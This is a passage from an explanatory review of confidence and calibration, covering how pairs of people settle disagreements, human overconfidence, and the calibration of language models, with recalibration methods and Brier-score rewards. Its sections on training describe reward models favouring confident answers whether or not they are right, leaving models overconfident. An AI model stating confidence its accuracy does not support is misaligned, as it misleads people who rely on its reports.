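When two people disagree, they usually say things like "I'm fairly sure" or "I was guessing" rather than give probabilities. The log-odds rule can't show whether such remarks help a pair choose well. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues tested this in *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), using a visual task simple enough to measure each person's skill precisely.

In each trial, both members of a pair saw two displays of six striped patches, one after the other, each for less than a tenth of a second. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person chose the display they thought contained it. They then learned each other's choices and, if they disagreed, talked until they settled on a joint answer. In most of the experiments, they then found out which display was correct.

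A person's sensitivity, s, is how sharply their choices shift from one display to the other as the contrast difference grows. Someone with twice the sensitivity does equally well with half the contrast difference. The researchers calculated s for the joint answers in the same way, so a pair gains from working together if its s is higher than its better member's.

### What the members might share

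Bahrami and colleagues compared four models of what information the two members of a pair share. Each model gives the highest sensitivity the pair could reach with that information. In the last three columns, the better member's sensitivity is 1 and the weaker member's is 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2.

| Model | What the members share | Pair's sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Only their choices | (s1 + s2) / 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
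| Behaviour and feedback | Choices, and from feedback who is usually right | the larger of s1 and s2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence sharing | How sure each is on this trial | (s1 + s2) / √2 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Signal sharing | What each saw, and separately how noisy their view is | √(s1² + s2²) | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

In the confidence-sharing model, a person's confidence is the contrast difference they seem to see, x, divided by σ, the typical size of the random error in what they see. A follow-up paper, *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012), describes how the pair then decides. The ratio x/σ is positive if a person favours one display and negative if they favour the other. The pair adds the two members' ratios and chooses the display that matches the sign of the total. When the members disagree, this means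 following the more confident one.

The formula follows from adding the two people's ratios. On average, each person's ratio equals the true contrast difference divided by σ, which is proportional to s. Dividing by σ also gives each person's random error the same size, 1. The total has a signal proportional to s1 + s2, but its random error is only √2 because independent errors partly cancel.

A weak partner adds as much noise to this total as a strong one, but less signal. The pair beats its better member only if (s1 + s2)/√2 is greater than s1, which means s2 must be more than about 41% of s1 (the exact fraction is √2 − 1). A partner who saw nothing would cut the pair's sensitivity to 71% of the better member's. Signal sharing avoids this loss because the pair knows how noisy each view is and can give a very noisy one almost no weight.

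The predicted loss from sharing confidence honestly arises because the same ratio, x/σ, can mean different chances of being right for different people. Suppose every target has the same contrast, c. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a person is right are then 2cx/σ², not x/σ. At a ratio of 1, an observer whose σ equals c is right 88% of the time, but one with 40% of that sensitivity is right only 69% of the time, because a noisy view more often produces a strong impression by chance. If both stated these calibrated probabilities and followed the log-odds rule, they would match the signal-sharing model, and a weak partner would never make the pair worse. The experiments mixed four levels of contrast, which reduces the discrepancy between ratio and accuracy but doesn't remove it.

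### Four experiments

In each of the 15 pairs in the first experiment, the weaker member was more than half as sensitive as the better member. The pairs were significantly more sensitive than their better members, which ruled out the coin-flip and behaviour-and-feedback models. The experiment couldn't distinguish between the two sharing models because their predictions are nearly identical for similarly sensitive partners.

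To distinguish signal sharing from confidence sharing, the researchers secretly added visual noise to the displays of 11 new pairs. The noise affected one member, both or neither, varying randomly between trials. Pairs outperformed their better member when both views were equally clear or equally noisy, but not when only one was noisy. When one member's sensitivity was less than about 40% of the other's, the pair usually did worse than its better member. Signal sharing predicted better results than the pairs achieved, while confidence sharing fitted well. A line fitted to the ratio of the pair's sensitivity to the better member's was 0.74 + 0.6 × (s2/s1), close to the 0.71 + 0.71 × (s2/s1) predicted by confidence sharing.

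The confidence-sharing model assumes that a member's confidence falls when their view gets noisier. A member who doesn't notice the noise harms the pair's performance more, because they still divide what they see by their usual σ and mistake noise for a clear signal. With a partner at 40% of the better member's sensitivity, the pair would then drop to 74% of the better member's sensitivity instead of 99%. The pair would do worse than its better member whenever the partner's relative sensitivity was below 58%, instead of below 41%. The fitted line gives 98% for a partner at 40%, so people's confidence probably did fall, at least partly, as their view got noisier, even though nobody had told them about the noise. A fact-checker who relies on an out-of-date encyclopedia may have no sign that their information is less reliable.

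The third experiment tested whether knowing who is usually right is enough for a pair to outperform its better member. Its 14 pairs could see each other's choices and got feedback, but couldn't talk. When they disagreed, the computer picked one member at random to decide for both. These pairs did not outperform their better members, as the behaviour-and-feedback model predicts.

In the last experiment, 11 pairs could talk but never learned whether they were right, and they still did better than their better members (p = 0.02). Without that feedback, they could not correct each other's confidence, so the confidence they expressed must already have been comparable enough to settle disagreements, though not necessarily calibrated.

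Bahrami and colleagues say they can't rule out another explanation, that pairs share what they saw and how reliable it was but use that information badly. Their formula also assumes that both members are good, and similarly good, at judging their own uncertainty. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) call this assumption too optimistic, because later work found that people differ widely in this ability. They adjusted the contrast for each of 32 participants to keep everyone's accuracy near 71%, and had them bet up to £1 on each answer. Even with accuracy matched, pairs did better when their members' bets discriminated better between right and wrong answers.

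### Talking with a weaker partner

In the 2012 follow-up, the researchers always gave the noisy display to the less sensitive member of each pair, and told the participants after each trial who had been right. This could have helped partners learn who was weaker, but the 15 pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better members. Another 15 pairs, who exchanged only a confidence rating on a five-step scale, did no worse than their better members.

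When both members had equally clear views, pairs who only talked gained the most, and pairs who both talked and gave ratings gained less. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that people in conversation treat each other's opinions as equally reliable, an assumption that does no harm when it is true. They do not settle why people keep doing this after repeated failures, but mention politeness and the weaker member's wish to contribute as possible reasons.

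### Pairs who never met

Pairs can gain accuracy without talking. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 students do the contrast task alone and state their confidence in each answer. Koriat then paired the responses of students with similar accuracy and took the more confident answer on every trial, after first rescaling everyone's confidence to the same average and spread so that habitually confident students wouldn't always decide the answer. The chosen answers were more accurate than the better member's in 18 of the 19 pairs, by about two percentage points on average. Adding a third student raised accuracy by another two points.

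The rule also worked for questions about which of two European countries was larger or had more people. But Koriat then tried it on questions that most people get wrong:

| Task | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast task | 68% | 70% | 65% |
| Areas of countries | 78% | 81% | 75% |
| Populations of countries | 80% | 82% | 77% |
| General knowledge, most people right | 81% | 86% | 75% |
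| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23% | 19% | 27% |
| Longer of two lines, most people right | 82% | 85% | 77% |
| Longer of two lines, most people wrong | 25% | 17% | 34% |

On misleading questions, the less confident answer was the better choice. The loss from following the more confident member was not statistically significant for general knowledge alone, but it was significant when Koriat combined the line task with a similar one about shapes.

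Koriat proposes that people sample clues from memory or from what they see, and feel confident when the clues agree. Because people with similar experience draw on similar clues, confidence rises with how popular an answer is, whether or not it is right. Most people's clues point to Oslo as the capital of Norway, so the more confident of two people is likely to be right. For Australia, many clues point to Sydney instead of Canberra, so the more confident person is likely to be wrong.

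People were far too confident on the 13 misleading general-knowledge questions, and those who answered wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly. Koriat found that people were right only 23% of the time, yet average confidence was 66% among those who were right and 71% among those who were wrong. Lowering everyone's confidence wouldn't stop a pair from following the wrong member. To avoid that, the pair would have to reverse the confidence ranking, and only on the misleading questions.

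That requires recognising the misleading questions in advance. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, in comments on the study reported by the British Psychological Society, asked whether any cues would help people do this. Without such cues, a good calibration record offers little protection, because better results on ordinary claims can hide errors on misleading ones, as the fact-checker's results on sport hid the errors on medicine.

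Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found that discussion made such errors worse. Forty pairs judged geographical statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which is false. On the misleading statements, individuals were about 80% confident but only 34% accurate. After discussion, the pairs were less accurate and more confident. Discussion improved accuracy on the other statements, so overall accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

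People do not always follow the more confident partner, however. That partner's answer prevailed in 65% of the disagreements about geography and in 58% of those in a similar experiment with lines. Koriat also discusses work by Trouche and colleagues on reasoning problems, where people often adopted a correct answer if the partner who gave it could justify it, even if that partner was less confident. A fact-checker who can open an official record can justify an answer in this way, while one who relies on memory is closer to the students judging whether Lima is west of Miami.

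Working together often raises confidence more than accuracy. *Confidence over competence* reports that when people judged moving dots while seeing a partner's responses, most pairs expressed more confidence without becoming more competent overall. Earlier work by Blanchard and others, cited in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, provides the most direct evidence about calibration. It found that errors increased more in overconfident pairs than in well-calibrated or underconfident ones.

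### When interaction beats the rule

Koriat paired people of similar accuracy. Bang and colleagues tested the same rule without matching partners, using 29 pairs who had done the contrast task together. When partners disagreed, some pairs saw only each other's confidence ratings, while others could also talk. The researchers compared each pair's joint answers with those of its more confident member.

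The rule beat the better member only when the weaker member was more than about 60% as sensitive. Interacting pairs did about as well as the rule when the weaker member was at least 80% as sensitive, and better than the rule when the difference in skill was larger. The pairs could still do worse than their better member alone, as those with a secretly degraded partner did.

Interaction probably helped because partners judged how reliable each other's confidence was. When they disagreed, they tended to follow the member whose confidence had the higher AUROC, though this explained only about 30% of the variation between pairs. Participants got feedback on every trial, so they had the information to judge this. In a real pair, someone who is often confident and wrong can lose influence, but the rule makes no such adjustment.

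Talking can also help people agree on what their words mean. Fusaroli and others, cited by Bang and colleagues, analyzed conversations from the original contrast experiments. They found that pairs gained more when both members used the same family of expressions, such as "slightly sure" and "very sure", than when one spoke of being sure and the other of knowing.

### Partners who match each other's confidence

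People also adjust how much confidence they express. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Bang and co-authors. Participants answered alone, then saw their partner's answer and confidence, and a computer took the more confident answer as the joint decision. Over many trials, partners' confidence became more similar than when they worked in isolation. Accuracy benefited most when the partners were similarly skilled.

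Matching helps similar partners because it removes differences in style. If two fact-checkers are equally accurate but one habitually says 95% and the other 65%, the bold one will win nearly every disagreement. Once they use the same range, whoever is more confident about a given claim is more likely to have better evidence.

When partners differ in skill, matching confidence hides which of them is more accurate. Suppose one fact-checker is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their errors are independent, and neither can tell which of their own answers are right. If both state their true accuracy as their confidence, the pair always follows the better one and gets 80% right. If both state 70% instead, their confidence gives no reason to prefer either, and settling disagreements by coin toss gets 70% right. Neither is calibrated in this second case, although their average confidence equals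 their average accuracy.

People can change the confidence they state without changing how confident they feel. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* used how much extra information people sought as a sign of their private confidence. Without feedback, both their stated confidence and their information-seeking shifted towards their partner's level. With feedback and a fixed rule for joint decisions, only their stated confidence shifted. So a person's record from working alone may be a poor guide to what their stated confidence means in a pair.

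Blanchard and colleagues looked for matching within single decisions, in 105 pairs answering general-knowledge questions. Partners' confidence converged quickly whether they talked or only saw each other's answers and ratings. Convergence predicted better accuracy only in pairs who didn't talk. Talking gave the highest accuracy overall, but matching didn't explain that gain.

### From two people to a person and an AI

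None of these pairs included an AI. Bahrami and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the 40% limit applies to other kinds of interaction, even between people. The figure comes from a particular model of noisy vision, so it can't be used as a cut-off for how accurate an AI must be compared with a fact-checker.

Bang and colleagues note that people tend to be underconfident in judgments about what they see and overconfident in judgments about what they know. They still expect the more-confident-member rule to work for knowledge, because confidence in the two kinds of judgment seems to have a common basis. Koriat's results on European countries support this. Li and Steyvers paired people with image classifiers in a test with noisy photographs, but they replaced each stated confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level.

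The benefits of conversation may be harder to reproduce with an AI. Bang and Frith (2017) argue in *Making better decisions in groups* that open discussion succeeds because people use arguments to reassess how reliable each opinion is. Seeing an AI's verdict with a percentage is closer to the condition in which Blanchard and colleagues' participants saw a partner's rating without talking. Pairs with at least one habitually confident member improved less in that condition than when they talked, while pairs of habitually unconfident people benefited equally from both. If people's confidence also drifts towards the AI's stated confidence, comparing the two may no longer show them where they and the AI differ in skill.

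Koriat's results suggest that how much partners' errors overlap will matter as much as how the partners communicate. When Koriat applied the rule to two sets of answers that the same person gave a week apart, the more confident answers beat the less confident ones by only 2.7 points, compared with 6.6 points for two different people. One person's two answers were strongly correlated (0.63), while two people's were almost independent (0.02). Similarly, an AI can correct the errors that misleading clues cause a fact-checker to make only if it doesn't rely on the same clues.

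## How well calibrated people and AI models are

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and language models show the same pattern.

### Hard and easy questions

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed seventy years of research on how well the probabilities people assign match the facts. In a typical laboratory study, people answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. American military personnel, employees of a research institute and British students were all grossly overconfident, to a similar degree. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a 1981 report by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, says that when people were 90% confident, typically only 75% of their answers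 were correct.

People also set ranges that are too narrow when they estimate a number. When they give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside it in 20% to 50% of cases.

But overconfidence depends on difficulty. In a 1962 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Oskamp asked psychology students, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists to judge from 200 personality-test profiles whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. In their first session, the students were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. On the profiles that a statistical formula rated as easy, all three groups were underconfident, with 87% of judgments right and an average confidence of 83%.

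An experiment with words played through noise had a similar result. Its five listeners looked well calibrated across all the words, but they were overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clearer ones.

### How much of the effect is statistical

Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation for this hard-easy effect. Confidence is a noisy estimate of the chance of being right, so when questions get harder, accuracy falls more than confidence does. The table shows invented results for a fact-checker who has no general tendency to be too sure or too unsure but often misjudges how hard a claim is.

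| Claims | Given 60% confidence | Given 75% | Given 90% | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67.5% | 60% |
| 100 medium | 20 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 75% |
| 100 easy | 10 | 30 | 60 | 82.5% | 90% |

The fact-checker is 7.5 points overconfident on the hard claims and 7.5 points underconfident on the easy ones, only because some hard claims look easy and some easy ones look hard. The same noise makes confidence differ from accuracy when the answers are sorted by confidence. Answers given with 90% confidence are right 83% of the time, and those given with 60% confidence are right 67%.

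This kind of noise doesn't explain why people are overconfident on average. In the table, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, but Oskamp's students were 8 points too confident over the whole set. Part of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that a short quiz can easily contain too many deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Kadane and Lichtenstein noted that nobody had tested whether the questions in these studies were independent, as their theory required, but they still suspected that the findings of widespread overconfidence were sound.

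A gap that comes from noise is as troublesome for an editor as any other, because the fact-checker in the table will still be overconfident on a list of hard claims. But it calls for a different remedy. Telling this fact-checker to be less confident would help on hard claims and do harm on easy ones. They need to get better at recognising which claims are hard.

### Weather forecasters and training

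Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to human overconfidence. The US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from across the country in 1967 and 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted a quarter of them, with more than 16,800 forecasts for each lead time. The forecast probabilities differed from the observed frequency of rain by an average of only 3 percentage points at the shortest lead time and 5 points at the longest.

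Forecasters were not always this well calibrated. In 1951, eight of them in Salt Lake City overestimated the probability of rain over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have been hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella for nothing than about getting wet. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the later improvement partly to forecasters' years of practice with probabilities.

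Feedback probably helps weather forecasters become well calibrated, because they soon learn whether it rained. But they also face much the same question every day, while each claim a fact-checker assesses is different. The forecasters' record shows that people can be well calibrated, but feedback alone might not be enough for fact-checkers.

Experiments that give people feedback on their calibration have had encouraging results on the task they train on. In 1958, Adams and Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed 14 of them their calibration curves after each of five sessions. Thirteen improved, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 48%. In a group of six who did not see their curves, the gap grew by 36%.

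Oskamp compared two kinds of training and found that both improved students' calibration, but only one improved their accuracy. Students who learned simple rules for reading the profiles went from 67% to 73% correct, while their confidence stayed at 78%. Students who received feedback on their calibration lowered their confidence from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

Training transfers less reliably to other tasks. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Nearly all the learning came from the first round of feedback. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) interpret such gains as people simply adjusting the numbers they report. A habit of saying 75% instead of 90% would help on questions about as hard as those in training but make people underconfident on easier ones.

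About a third of the participants in the 1980 training study used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training, so a team should test its fact-checker before paying for a course. It also isn't clear how long the benefits of training last. *Developing expert political judgment* criticises earlier training research for relying on students, who often had little motivation, and on single sessions, which could not show whether improvements persisted.

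### What each measure of a model's confidence captures

Researchers read a model's confidence from its token probabilities, ask the model to state it, measure how often its answers to the same question agree, or train a probe on the model's internal activity. These methods have different weaknesses.

Token probabilities become hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael and colleagues found that once a model's reasoning had named option C as the answer, the probability of the final "C" was heavily biased. That probability then mostly shows that the answer matches the reasoning, which may be wrong. Agreement between runs has a similar weakness, because a model that makes the same mistake in all 50 runs has a confidence of 100%. A probe is trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so it may fail on questions unlike the ones in its training data. The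 confidence a model states depends on how someone asks for it.

### Why training raises confidence

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern neural networks used to classify images were overconfident. Early results for language models were more promising. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted.

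The first stage of a language model's training encourages calibration. The model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and its penalty for each word is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If "true" comes next in 70% of similar passages, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "true" a probability of 70%.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which usually makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after this training, using four-option exam questions. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the ECE, calculated over all four options, rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of that increase came from the training itself, and only about 0.03 came from presenting the questions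 as a chat.

One cause of overconfidence in AI models is the reward models that score their answers during training. Developers often train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence from Leng and colleagues that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right. This tendency may also have affected GPT-4.

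Xiao and colleagues have studied preference collapse, in which a model concentrates nearly all its probability on the answer people like best. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, for example, the model gives the first answer a probability close to 100%, which no longer reflects the disagreement.

Rewarding correct answers instead doesn't solve the problem. If a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward doesn't depend on the confidence it states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its ECE fell only from 0.34 to 0.32 on mathematical tests and rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on others.

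### Confidence in their own answers

Models are also more confident in an answer if it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a multiple-choice question with one of the four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in either the model's part of the chat or the user's. Confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared in the model's part, on average by 16 points when measured by the token probability of "true", 18 points with stated percentages and 27 points with verbal labels such as "somewhat high".

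This suggests a simple remedy of copying the model's answer into a user's message before asking for its confidence. Doing so lowered the ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 with the three methods. However, three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The same remedy might make calibration worse on easy questions, where models can already be underconfident.

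### Results from 2025 and 2026

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The questions about age at death show the hard-easy effect clearly, because life tables give the true probability that each answer is right. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance of being right was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92%.

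Models that developers marketed for reasoning did much better on these questions than the other models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others, and their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04, compared with 0.15.

Reasoning ability hasn't fixed poor calibration on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its probability of success on each, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight problems that had already been solved and five with faulty wording.

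| Stated chance of success | Problems | Mean stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| All | 87 | 62% | 10% |

The model's own estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems. It solved nine, each with a computer-checked proof. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by estimating 50% every time.

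Some of this overconfidence arises because the model chose problems it predicted it could solve, which were bound to include many whose difficulty it had underestimated. The model also gave these probabilities before it had an answer, so they don't measure confidence in a finished one. They are closer to fact-checkers' guesses about which claims they will be able to settle.

The ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. But with only nine successes, the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.91. Five of the nine also came from two arguments that each settled several related problems, so the evidence for the ranking is weaker than nine independent successes would provide.

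In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested a task closer to fact-checking. Models from six laboratories searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. In one version the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other the evidence was buried among irrelevant ones. The table shows the buried-evidence results, only for answers that included a numerical confidence.

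| Laboratory and model | Answers at 90–100% confidence | Their mean confidence | Their accuracy | Accuracy of answers below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | 76 | 94% | 93% | 43% of 47 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | 81 | 94% | 89% | 62% of 37 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 99% | 80% | 9% of 11 |
| Meta, Muse-Spark 1.2 | 101 | 97% | 78% | 55% of 22 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 98% | 81% | 20% of 5 |
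| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | 85 | 93% | 92% | 57% of 37 |

In the top confidence band (90% or above), the models from Alibaba, Anthropic and Zhipu were close to calibrated, while those from Google, Meta and OpenAI were 17 to 19 points overconfident. When the evidence was buried, Qwen3.8-Max's overall accuracy fell from 87% to 74%, but the model gave 76 answers in the top band instead of 105, so that band stayed accurate. An editor who accepted only those answers would have lost little accuracy.

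Sánchez does not rank the models, because there were only 41 different questions and the automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong when they used unexpected wording. In the original grading, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a confidence of at least 80%. A provisional regrading reduced this to about 50%, so the gaps in the table are probably somewhat too large.

A model's confidence can also be uninformative or misleading. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and the oldest writer's was about hockey tickets. Three models did no better than guessing, yet their average confidence was between 73% and 88%. For five of the six models, more confident answers were either no more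 likely to be right than less confident ones, or less likely.

Lee used only three texts and picked them because they contradicted stereotypes, so the result is weak evidence of how common such failures are. The pattern resembles Koriat's results with misleading questions, where people who were wrong were more confident than people who were right.

### People and models on the same questions

Comparisons between people and models are fair only if both answer the same questions, because difficulty strongly affects calibration. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option questions covering spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. The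 only human participant, a volunteer, answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 | 83% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 71% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 77% | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55% | 0.344 |

Two models had slightly better Brier scores than the volunteer, but the difference was smaller than the variation between the models' own runs. The volunteer had the lowest ECE of all. Five of the models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score someone would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

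The volunteer's confidence was also more informative than the models'. If the volunteer had given every answer the same calibrated confidence, their Brier score would have been 0.208. Varying their confidence improved the score by 0.103, compared with 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models matched the volunteer's Brier score by getting more answers right.

One volunteer can't represent people in general, and some of the questions are unusual for fact-checking. On the unknowable questions, the best-calibrated models tended to be underconfident. They often gave 25% confidence, the rate expected from guessing, although they were right more often than that.

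### Correcting confidence with past answers

Lichtenstein and colleagues mention an early form of recalibration from 1975, in which Shuford and Brown fitted a straight line to a person's calibration curve. The usual methods today are Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

They all start in the same way:

1. Collect answers that the model did not see in training, each with its confidence and whether it was right.
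2. Set some of them aside for testing.
3. Fit the correction to the rest.
4. Apply it to the answers set aside, and check their calibration.

The first step matters because a model that had memorised the answers would be right nearly every time it was sure, so its answers would show no overconfidence to correct. The last step guards against a correction that fits only chance patterns in one sample.

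Platt scaling adjusts the log-odds of the confidence, ln(p / (1 − p)), with two numbers:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A computer finds the values of a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely. If we give each of the fact-checker's 200 answers the mean confidence of its bin, a is about 0.43 and b is about 0.11. A confidence of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, so the new log-odds are 0.43 × 2.94 + 0.11 = 1.37, which is a confidence of 80%. The same formula turns 85% into 70%. Both new confidences match the accuracy in their bins.

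Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks, adjusts confidence with a single number, T. A classifier or language model computes a raw score for each possible answer, and temperature scaling divides every score by T before the scores are converted into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers confidence by bringing the probabilities closer together. The same answer still has the highest score, so the verdict doesn't change. With only two possible answers, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Fitting T to the fact-checker's answers gives a value of about 2, which lowers 95% confidence to 81%.

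Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular formula. It only requires that the corrected confidence never fall as the stated confidence rises:

1. Sort the answers by stated confidence, and start with the accuracy at each level.
2. If a higher level has lower accuracy than the one below it, merge the two and use their combined accuracy.
3. Repeat until accuracy never falls from one level to the next.

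In the fact-checker's table, accuracy rises from bin to bin, so each bin's corrected value is its own accuracy (55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 80%). If only 30 of the 50 answers in the 80–90% bin had been right, that bin's accuracy would be 60%, lower than the 65% in the bin below. The method would then merge the two bins and give both their combined accuracy of 56/90, or 62%.

Isotonic regression can correct distortions of almost any shape, as long as higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. But it needs more data than Platt or temperature scaling, because it also fits rises in accuracy that are due to chance. With a few hundred answers, the other two methods are usually safer.

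### Rewarding a model for accurate confidence

Developers can also change the model itself, by including its stated confidence in the reward. Wang and colleagues describe a common formula, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence:

reward = z − (c − z)²

The squared term is the Brier score for one answer. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning the expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 95%, its reward is about 1.00 when right and −0.90 when wrong, an average of 0.24. If it states 60%, its reward is 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. When the stated confidence is correct, the expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p², so more accurate answers still increase the reward.

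When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this reward, the model's ECE on mathematical tests fell from 0.34 to 0.14, its AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 65%.

They also found a weakness in the method. During training, a model tries out answers and confidence values and learns from the rewards. Before this training, the models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. A model gets almost no feedback on a value it almost never tries, so it hardly learns when to use it. The researchers prove that the strength of the learning signal for each value is limited by how often the model produces it.

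To fix this, they add an earlier training stage that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 40%, so right answers get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%. The average target across all 50 answers is still 40%. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers for each target, but from the wrong answers it learns only the confidence, not the faulty reasoning. Adding this stage lowered the ECE on mathematics to 0.09.

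### Why a correction can fail on new tasks

A correction learned on one kind of task reflects how hard that task was. Sánchez and Lee both tested three of the same models, and Sánchez also gave them a short chart-reading test. The table compares the models' average confidence with their accuracy. For the document search, it uses the version without irrelevant files, and for the age task, the version without background information.

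| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: confidence / accuracy | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 98% / 97% | 89% / 97% | 98% / 84% |
| Searching documents | 99% / 83% | 92% / 89% | 100% / 85% |
| Matching writers to ages | 64% / 63% | 67% / 94% | 87% / 76% |

A correction fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol's document searches would lower its usual confidence of 98% or 99% to about 83%. On the charts, where the model was right 97% of the time, that would be 14 points too low. Claude Fable 5 was slightly overconfident on the documents but very underconfident about the writers' ages, so it would need corrections in opposite directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by 11 to 15 points on all three tasks, so a single correction would have worked better for it.

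Training with a Brier reward has the same limitation. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics without the extra stage, its calibration improved much less on other subjects, such as trivia and reading comprehension, where its ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Adding the extra stage reduced it to 0.18, about twice its value on mathematics. Even within mathematics, the model trained without that stage did not lower its confidence enough on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a harder test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

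An editor who switches a model from sport claims to medical ones should therefore test the correction on some medical claims first. Checking about 80 answers would be enough to find the largest mismatches in the table.

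## What people do with an AI's stated confidence

In the most common workflow, a fact-checker sees an AI's verdict with its corrected confidence, such as "80%", and decides whether to accept it. Most experiments show that people follow an AI more readily when its confidence is high, but far fewer show that this makes people's final answers more accurate.

### Showing confidence to people

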